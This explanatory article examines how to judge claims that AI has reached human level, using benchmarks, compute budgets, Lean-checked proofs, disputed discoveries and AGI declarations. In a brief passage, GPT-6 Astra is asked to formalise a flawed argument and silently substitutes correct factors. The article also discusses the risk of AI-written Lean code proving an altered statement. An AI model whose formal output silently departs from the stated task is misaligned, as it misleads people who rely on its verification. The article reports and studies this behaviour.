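ARC Prize ran o3 twice in December 2024, at computing levels that OpenAI chose. With six attempts at each puzzle, the model scored 75.7% at an estimated cost of about $27 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. The second run cost about $453,000 more than the first and solved about 12 more puzzles, or about $38,000 for each extra puzzle.

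The o3 that OpenAI released four months later was a different model with less computing power available. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the same hidden set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, where effort controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At high effort the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a reliable score. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in March 2025, o3 scored under 3%, although each of its puzzles had been solved by at least two members of the public.

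The narrow claim about the December model is accurate when the budget is stated. The broad claim was premature even for that model, because two people who tried a comparable hidden set scored 97% and 98%. Two people are a small sample, but the result on ARC-AGI-2 supports the same conclusion. AI systems had reached human level on puzzles of this general kind by September 2026 at the latest, when Astra outperformed the typical human tester on ARC-AGI-3.

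More computing power may also explain why OpenAI reported a higher score on FrontierMath than Epoch AI did. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests this as one of three possible reasons, along with better software around the model and a different selection of problems (180 in OpenAI's test, 290 in Epoch's). The smaller o3-mini model showed a similar gap. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported over 32% when the model could run Python code, while Epoch got 11% with its own software.

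Because of these differences, the crossing date can only be given as a range. If OpenAI's own figure for o3-mini counts, a publicly available model solved a quarter of the problems at the end of January 2025. If only Epoch's tests count, a model did so by November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 38%. That month Epoch had also raised the limit on how much text models could work with tenfold, because they kept reaching the previous limit. By either date, the broad claim made in December 2024 was premature.

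Neither the 25% nor the 10% is exact, because the benchmark had many errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

### One model with two kinds of software

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, discover the goal and reach it, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. Leading models scored below 1% at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

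In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model also did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to two features of ARC Prize's standard test software. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters.

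OpenAI changed both features so that the software kept the reasoning and, when the record grew too long, replaced it with a summary, a process called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The higher score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester, so better elicitation did not show that Sol had already reached human level unnoticed.

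Astra came out five weeks later. ARC Prize tested it on hidden games with the standard software and with an adapter that kept its reasoning between requests and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort. These are four of them, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | With the adapter |
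|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The adapter raised Astra's score by 36 percentage points at maximum effort and by 45 at high effort. The software mattered far more than the effort level, since Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard software at maximum effort. Astra also cost less to run with the adapter at every effort level.

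In its launch post, OpenAI reported the best result at any effort level and disclosed this in a disclaimer. An early draft gave 98.6%, which matches the adapter score at maximum effort. Choosing the best of six runs made little difference here, because all six adapter scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize argues that its standard software makes comparisons fair because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. OpenAI replies that customers use its models with retained reasoning, so a test that removes that reasoning measures a product nobody uses.

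Both scores are reasonable, depending on the claim. The standard score is better for ranking models from different companies, and the adapter score is better for describing what Astra can do in practice. The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. But adding tools can make the comparison unfair to people. ARC Prize ran a third test in which Astra could write and run its own code, and warned that the human testers had no such help, not even a scratch pad.

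With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. The narrow claim, which names the adapter, is therefore accurate, and Astra crossed that threshold sometime between late July and early September 2026.

Sometimes the tested model isn't the one released. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In such cases, no single model may have achieved all the scores reported for a model family.

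### What a high score predicts outside the test

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone and a step change in what models can do. It also repeated its warning from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed goals and always respond to an action in the same way, which is rarely true of real life. The foundation had said something similar about o3 in 2024, noting that the model still failed some very easy puzzles.

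The broad claim that Astra learns unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do is therefore unresolved. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also lists Astra's scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, but these come without human results for comparison and don't measure how quickly Astra learned.

The bar exam is also an imperfect measure of the ability to do a lawyer's job. Its questions concern general legal principles rather than the law of any one state, and Martínez points out that practising lawyers don't spend their days answering multiple-choice questions. The exam may predict even less for a language model than for a person, because a model can get the same mark without skills that people who pass usually have, such as interviewing a client or finding a missing document.

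FrontierMath tests a narrower skill than mathematical research. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, and nobody checks whether the model could prove that answer correct. A model, like a person, might guess well from partial reasoning, but a published theorem needs a proof.

Many benchmarks come with no evidence that they measure what their names suggest. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had either a contested definition of the ability being tested or no definition. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that the test measured that ability. A claim that a model has reached human level at "reasoning" based on such a test is hard to check, even if the test was scored correctly.

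### When a benchmark no longer separates the best models

A small lead at the top of a ranking may be only noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant.

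The saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the uncertainty in that gap. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the top five scores can't be told apart. For example, if the best model scores 0.90 and the fifth-best 0.88 on a 400-question benchmark, the index compares the 0.02 gap with its uncertainty.

1. Take the square root of the number of questions to get the effective size: √400 = 20.
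2. Work out the standard error of the gap: √[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 20] ≈ 0.099.
3. Divide the gap by the standard error: 0.02 / 0.099 ≈ 0.20.
4. Square the result and put it into the exponential formula: exp(−0.20²) ≈ 0.96.

Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high and 0.9 or more as very high, so this benchmark has almost stopped distinguishing the leading models. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those had 0.9 or more. When an announcement is based on a new record, a lead of a point or two is therefore often no evidence of greater ability.

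The count of 29 depends heavily on taking the square root in step 1. Akhtar and colleagues do this because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look far less saturated than the rest. If the example used the full 400 questions instead of their square root, its index would be 0.44, which is only moderate. When they used the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, only 11 stayed in the same band of the scale, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact number of saturated benchmarks.

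They also found that keeping test questions private did not seem to prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to conclude much. Private questions are still worthwhile because they protect against contamination, even if the best models' scores eventually converge.

A high index alone doesn't show that AI has solved the task. If the scores in the example were 0.10 and 0.08, the index would still be 0.95, even though the best model would fail nine questions in ten. The formula measures only how close the models' scores are to one another. It uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the index can be high whether the models have mastered the task or are all stuck short of it. A new method can later widen the gap between them again. Even scores near 100% show mastery only if the questions are sound and cover the ability in the claim.

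The word "saturates" can therefore mislead. OpenAI used it to mean that Astra had reached the top of the scale, with 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. By Akhtar and colleagues' definition, the benchmark was not saturated, because every other released model scored far lower and the index would have been close to zero.

### Test scores and paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests more directly whether AI can do people's jobs. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that professionals were paid to complete, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025 and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort.

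In the same results, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on unfamiliar games, matched a professional on only about 21% of paid projects. Both figures can be accurate because the game score is relative to a typical member of the public, while the index is relative to professionals. The projects also require a finished product that a client would accept, so one serious mistake can make otherwise good work unacceptable.

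The four checks apply to this index too. Anthropic published the figure for its own model, and the effort level is part of the claim. At 41.3%, the best agent still falls short on most projects, so it would be premature to announce that AI does freelance work as well as professionals. But the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so any judgment about this threshold should be based on a recent test.

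The index also leaves out work that people and AI do together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that researchers usually call a problem solved once a system alone beats a human baseline, and argue for testing teams of people and AI as well. A freelancer who corrects an agent's mistakes could deliver good work on many of the projects the agent fails alone, and the 41.3% doesn't count any of them.

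## Checking claims of solved problems and scientific discoveries

Unlike a benchmark score, a claim that AI has solved an open problem or found something new in nature can't be checked against an answer key, because nobody knew the answer beforehand. Anyone scoring such a claim has to ask whether the result is correct, whether it is new, and how much of the work the AI did.

Proof checkers, blind tests and laboratory experiments can show that a result credited to AI is correct. Finding out whether it is new requires searching the literature and asking specialists. Determining how much of the work the AI did requires the prompts, drafts, logs and training data, most of which the developer holds.

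A result can be correct without being new. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is correct, but as Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains, it follows a 1995 account of the proof that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had already found. Anthropic did not claim that the theorem was newly proved.

| Announcement | Narrow reading | Verdict | Broad reading | Verdict |
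|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, November 2020 | Came close to laboratory results in a blind test | Accurate | Finds any protein's shape as well as a laboratory | Premature, no crossing date |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Scored 35 points out of 42 | Accurate | Matches the best young competitors | Premature, −12 months |
| Erdős problems, October 2025 | GPT-5 solved ten unsolved problems | Premature, no crossing date | AI can solve open Erdős problems | Premature, −6 to −11 weeks |
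| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | A smooth force can make a smooth fluid flow break down | Accurate | AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem | Accurate, +3 days |
| CRISPR-like enzymes, September 2026 | AI agents found an unpublished enzyme system | Accurate | AI made a biological discovery on its own | Unresolved |

### Blind tests and official marks

Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and working out one shape in a laboratory can take years. In CASP, a contest held every two years, programs predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The organisers can therefore check the predictions against answers that were not available to the programs.

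In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 at CASP, whose organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory work. One research group had failed for a decade to interpret its data on a protein, but with AlphaFold's prediction it determined the structure in half an hour.

DeepMind called AlphaFold "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". That was accurate if it meant predicting the shape of most single proteins. An ordinary reader would probably take it to mean that computers could replace the laboratory, and the evidence is against that. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions with raw laboratory data. Many matched closely, but some differed in overall shape or in detail, even in regions AlphaFold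 had rated very high confidence.

The International Mathematical Olympiad also provides independent markers. Contestants have to write full proofs, whereas FrontierMath accepts an answer without a proof. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points, the cut-off for a gold medal. Three former medallists had marked the proofs for OpenAI, which published them. Two days later DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini, whose proofs the Olympiad's own coordinators had marked.

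About a tenth of Olympiad contestants win gold, so "gold" misleads readers who assume it means first place. In 2025, five contestants solved all six problems. The claim that AI had matched the best contestants was a year early. In July 2026, AFP reported perfect scores for systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu.

### What a proof checker checks

An unsolved problem in mathematics has no answer key, but a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

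Writing formal proofs used to take people years. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and has about 500,000 lines. AI generated Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

"Checked in Lean" can still mean several things. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to ask of AI-written code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

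1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean accepts it without errors?
3. Does it prove that statement, rather than an altered one?
4. Does it avoid exploiting a bug in Lean itself?

Buzzard uses a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can differ from the intended one. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Writing "natural numbers" in Lean instead of "positive whole numbers" makes the statement false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept this as a well-formed statement, but no legitimate proof of it exists. A mistake that makes a hard theorem easy is more dangerous, because Lean can then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

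OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

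A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, the model instead used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof of the statement.

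### Navier–Stokes and the proofs of autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official description gives four versions of the problem, A to D, and settling any one resolves it.

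On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, complained that reporters had heard the claim on a call before anyone could examine it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published the same day, came with a written proof and Lean code. The system had proved versions C and D of the problem, showing that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can develop a singularity while its energy stays finite. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) specifies that this holds at every fixed viscosity.

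OpenAI's result doesn't settle versions A and B, which concern a fluid with no outside force, so someone who thinks the unforced case is the real question might call the headline premature. But the official problem also accepts the forced case. Charles Fefferman, the mathematician who wrote the problem's description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled it was solved (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The agents had found the proof on 5 September, three days before the announcement.

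Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof differs from the written one. For one estimate, the paper assumes control of four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the Lean code requires five. Elsewhere the two use different arguments for different bounds. The researchers say that Lean hasn't checked the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. This matters to readers who want to learn from the paper, but it doesn't change the verdict, because the theorem still holds.

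A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a known estimate. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes a statement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof." Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

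The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof against Buzzard's four questions. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one stated in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. Two checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, which addresses the worry about bugs in Lean. The certificate covers the original hypothesis; Alpöge's code also proves a generalised version.

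Three more results came within the following two weeks:

- **VP ≠ VNP, 23 November.** For the square of numbers a, b over c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can work out determinants of large squares quickly. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that no method using only additions and multiplications can do the same for permanents, because the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).
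- **The invariant subspace problem, 2 December.** Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude. It constructs a bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space that maps no closed subspace into itself, apart from the two trivial ones. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed proof checkers, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.
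- **The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, 4 December.** An internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. GeekRadar reported that the main result is proved in Lean.

### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

Less than a year before the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI staff wrongly claimed mathematical discoveries. The claims concerned some of the hundreds of problems left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues these problems on a website and marks one "open" if he doesn't know of a solution.

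Earlier in October 2025, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had correctly reported that GPT-5 found a published solution, about 20 years old, to a problem marked open. Two mathematicians, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, then ran thousands of GPT-5 queries and found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on 11 others. Sellke's wording was accurate but left out where the solutions came from.

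Around 17 October Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, turned this into a claim that GPT-5 had solved "10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". About a day later, Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found existing solutions in papers he hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post, and Bubeck acknowledged that the solutions came from the literature. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025) reports the exchange.

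Weil's sentence was false even on a narrow reading, because the problems he called "previously unsolved" already had solutions. For the same reason, it can't be given a crossing date. GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding those solutions. Old results that use different terminology are hard to find, and the specialist who ran the catalogue had missed all ten.

The broad claim, that AI could solve open Erdős problems, came true soon afterwards. The exact date depends on what counts:

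- In October 2025 itself, the Lean project's timeline records an AI-written formal proof for problem 707. People had found the mathematics, though, and a counterexample had been in print since 1947.
- At the end of November, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 as the website stated it. The wording had lost a condition, which made the problem easier than the one Erdős had posed.
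- In early January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle solved problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had done this "more or less autonomously", and nobody had found the result in earlier literature.

The January date is the safest. It makes the announcement about 11 weeks premature, or six weeks if the easier version of problem 124 counts. By May 2026 an OpenAI model had produced a proof on a much more famous question, Erdős's unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Tech Jack Solutions, nine mathematicians, including Bloom, confirmed the proof in a companion paper.

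### How much the AI did

OpenAI gave about 10,000 agents the Navier–Stokes problem, and they needed 88 hours. People helped by giving different groups different versions of the problem and using OpenAI's Codex software to pass useful ideas between groups. After an easier problem was solved, they also moved agents from other problems to this one and showed them the easier problem's solution. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

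Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed the strategy. They stacked infinitely many smooth flows so that the combination broke down, but the force this required wasn't smooth. Quanta Magazine describes that as the remaining hurdle, and Fefferman called the two men the heroes of the story. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so relying on this strategy doesn't make "AI solved it" false, but it would count heavily against a claim that AI had solved the problem from scratch.

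A dispute over training data is harder to settle, because any further evidence would have to come from OpenAI's training records. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on related equations for almost a year and putting all their drafts into Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour about the pair's work. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before publication, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. In OpenAI's favour, the two groups' results on the simpler Euler equations are different theorems, one with an outside force and one without.

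Some mathematicians publish a record of who did what. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), on fluid flow through porous material, states that Claude reconstructed the earlier argument and that Claude and Codex wrote most of the text and tracked the constants. Claude's first version was too complicated, and the human authors simplified it with their own ideas. In Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. "AI proved the Riemann hypothesis" is therefore shorthand for months of joint work by an expert and a model.

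The enzyme claim raises the same problem, but here there is no proof checker. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

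Anthropic had told The New York Times that Claude does not train on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them. If both statements are true, the Copenhagen work can't have leaked by either route. The reply doesn't address Mestre's preferred explanation, which was human guidance. The prompts and logs of the 21-hour search would show whether somebody pointed the agents towards the right family of enzymes.

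The dispute does not undermine the narrow claim, because Mestre's complaint implies that the system is real and that nobody had published it. Whether AI discovered it independently is unresolved, and so is its importance, since in early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. A resemblance in DNA suggests a function, but biologists would have to make and test the enzymes to confirm it.

### Whether cheap checking brings quick answers

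If easy checks lead to quick corrections, claims that a computer or a single expert can test should be settled faster than claims that can only be tested with a laboratory or a company's private records.

| Claim | What settles it | Time from claim to settlement |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's contest score | Laboratory structures already in hand | 0 days |
| DeepMind's Olympiad score | Official marking before the announcement | 0 days |
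| Ten Erdős problems | An expert who recognises the error | About 1 day |
| Riemann hypothesis | Running proof checkers | 1 day |
| Navier–Stokes theorem | Running proof checkers | 28 days at most |
| AlphaFold as a replacement for the laboratory | Comparison with raw data on many proteins | About 3 years |
| Enzyme system's novelty and function | Search logs and experiments | Open in early October 2026 |

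The 28 days end on 6 October, when Bastounis and colleagues, who were looking for faults, accepted that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. The real figure is probably much lower. The Clay institute's process is slower, since it requires a solution to appear in an approved outlet and then withstand at least two years of scrutiny. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

The pattern fits the prediction, but seven claims chosen for their prominence can't establish it. Fame may partly explain how quickly the claims were checked. Dozens of volunteers compiled the Riemann proof overnight because the Riemann hypothesis is so famous. On the same day, a 940-page human proof of the generalised version drew reports of errors within about eight hours. Readers had found the errors with AI models. OpenAI's 722 papers got much less attention. In mid-November, weeks after their release, Buzzard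 noted that many of the papers with Lean code had still not been through all four of his checks, although anyone with a large enough computer could have run most of those checks.

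## Checking declarations of general intelligence

The Riemann claim took a day to check because everyone already agreed on what the hypothesis said. People don't agree on what a machine must do to count as generally intelligent, so they can accept all of a model's test results and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

Readers can usually still extract a testable claim from the declaration. For the narrow reading, they can replace the disputed word ("think", "AGI") with whatever the system had done by the date of the announcement. The broad reading is best checked against a definition that the announcer had already published. If there isn't one, readers can try several definitions and see whether the verdict changes.

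| Declaration | Narrow reading | Verdict | Broad reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, November 1957 | A program proves theorems in logic | Late, +15 months | Machines think as people do | Premature, no crossing date |
| The Navy's perceptron, July 1958 | A simulated network learned to tell left from right | Accurate | A machine learns from experience as people do | Premature, no crossing date |
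| "Sparks" of AGI, March 2023 | GPT-4 does a wide range of tasks, many of them nearly as well as people | Late, about +7 months | AI has begun to match people's general intelligence | Premature, no crossing date |
| Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None, because neither man named a test | Unresolved | AI has roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities | Unresolved |

### Thinking machines in the 1950s

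In January 1956 Herbert Simon told a class in Pittsburgh that he and Allen Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. This was the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic, using rules of thumb to decide which steps to try. No computer had run it yet. Simon had tested it by handing cards to relatives and students, who each acted out one part of the program. A computer first produced a proof with it that August, so Simon's remark was about seven months early even on a narrow reading. His later public statement is a better one to score because he made this remark in a classroom.

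In November 1957 Simon told the Operations Research Society of America that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". He and Newell published the talk early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It also contained famous forecasts, including one that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but this section doesn't count forecasts.

By then the Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical basis of mathematics. One of its proofs was neater than the one in the book. The claim that a machine could prove theorems was therefore true, though it came 15 months after the first computer proof. The broader claim that machines could think was premature. A person who can prove theorems can usually also follow a recipe or hold a conversation,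 and readers assume the same of a machine that "thinks", but the Logic Theorist could do nothing outside logic.

The Navy similarly extrapolated from one task to a general ability. On 8 July 1958, The New York Times reported that the Navy had revealed "the embryo of an electronic computer" that it expected to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. These were forecasts, but the headline, *New Navy Device Learns by Doing*, presented learning as an existing ability.

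No such device existed yet. Reporters in Washington saw an ordinary IBM computer simulating a perceptron, a simple neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After fifty attempts, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. That claim is accurate, but a network with a single trainable layer cannot do some equally simple tasks. Such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold, *t*. Suppose its inputs are two lamps, each counting as 1 when lit and 0 when dark, and it should output "yes" when exactly one is lit.

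1. With both lamps dark the total is 0 and the answer should be "no", so *t* must be at least 0.
2. With one lamp lit the answer should be "yes", so each weight must be greater than *t*.
3. With both lamps lit, the total is then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*. The network answers "yes" when it should answer "no".

More training cannot overcome this limit. Rosenblatt put a layer of fixed random connections in front of the trainable one. This arrangement can handle small cases like the lamps, but larger versions of the problem need impractically many connections. Because of these limits, the machine did not learn as people do.

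### "Sparks" in GPT-4

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Microsoft researchers on 22 March 2023, concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. Its lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, later moved to OpenAI and took part in the Erdős episode.

Bubeck's team didn't know what data GPT-4 had been trained on, so it might have memorized the answers to standard tests. They made up new tasks, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, and tried the model on mathematics, law, medicine and reasoning about people's beliefs. They called their approach somewhat subjective and informal. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests exactly because the team had used an unreleased version of the model.

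GPT-4's breadth was real, as its bar exam pass suggests. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the model finished training "in August or so" of 2022. The narrow claim therefore came just after the six-month limit and counts as late. It was late because OpenAI waited a long time to release GPT-4, not because Microsoft was slow.

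The team took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, which includes planning and learning from experience. They acknowledged that GPT-4 was poor at planning and didn't learn from experience, so it fell short of their own standard. GPT-4 also fell short on a later measure. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts tests of human intelligence to AI and scores ten areas of ability against the standard of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, contributed to this definition, but 27% is so low that the broad claim would still be premature under moderately different scoring.

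### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman hedged his statements about Astra, whereas Huang said "AGI has arrived" without qualification. Brockman told reporters that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces rather than in one big moment, and that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). Axios reported that he said of the moment when AGI arrived, "I think it might be about this model". His plainest remark was "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, 2026). Headlines left out the hedges, as in The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

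The date of the supposed crossing is vague. In the pre-launch Stratechery interview, Brockman said that the model to cross most people's AGI threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. Willison (2026) noted on launch day that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored Astra level with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Astra's overall ability amounts to AGI, then by those scores an AI system had reached it before September.

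Brockman's most testable claim was that Astra could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, "often at superhuman speed". He treated this skill as a possible start of the AGI era. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, so it can operate a lot of ordinary software. But computer use is one useful skill, and neither man said it was the test of general intelligence.

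On 10 September, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, published a comparison of Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The society found that neither statement had specified "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold", and that no generally accepted test exists. For some of the proposed tests, including Turing's imitation game, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models, and for others nobody had tested Astra directly. The society also warned against combining the achievements of several systems. For example, a more capable internal model had found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it.

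### Astra under several definitions

Each definition below sets a different threshold, and the verdict on "Astra is AGI" changes with it.

| Definition | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Premature |
| DeepMind's levels, "emerging" | At least equals an unskilled person at a wide range of mental tasks | Late, at least +34 months |
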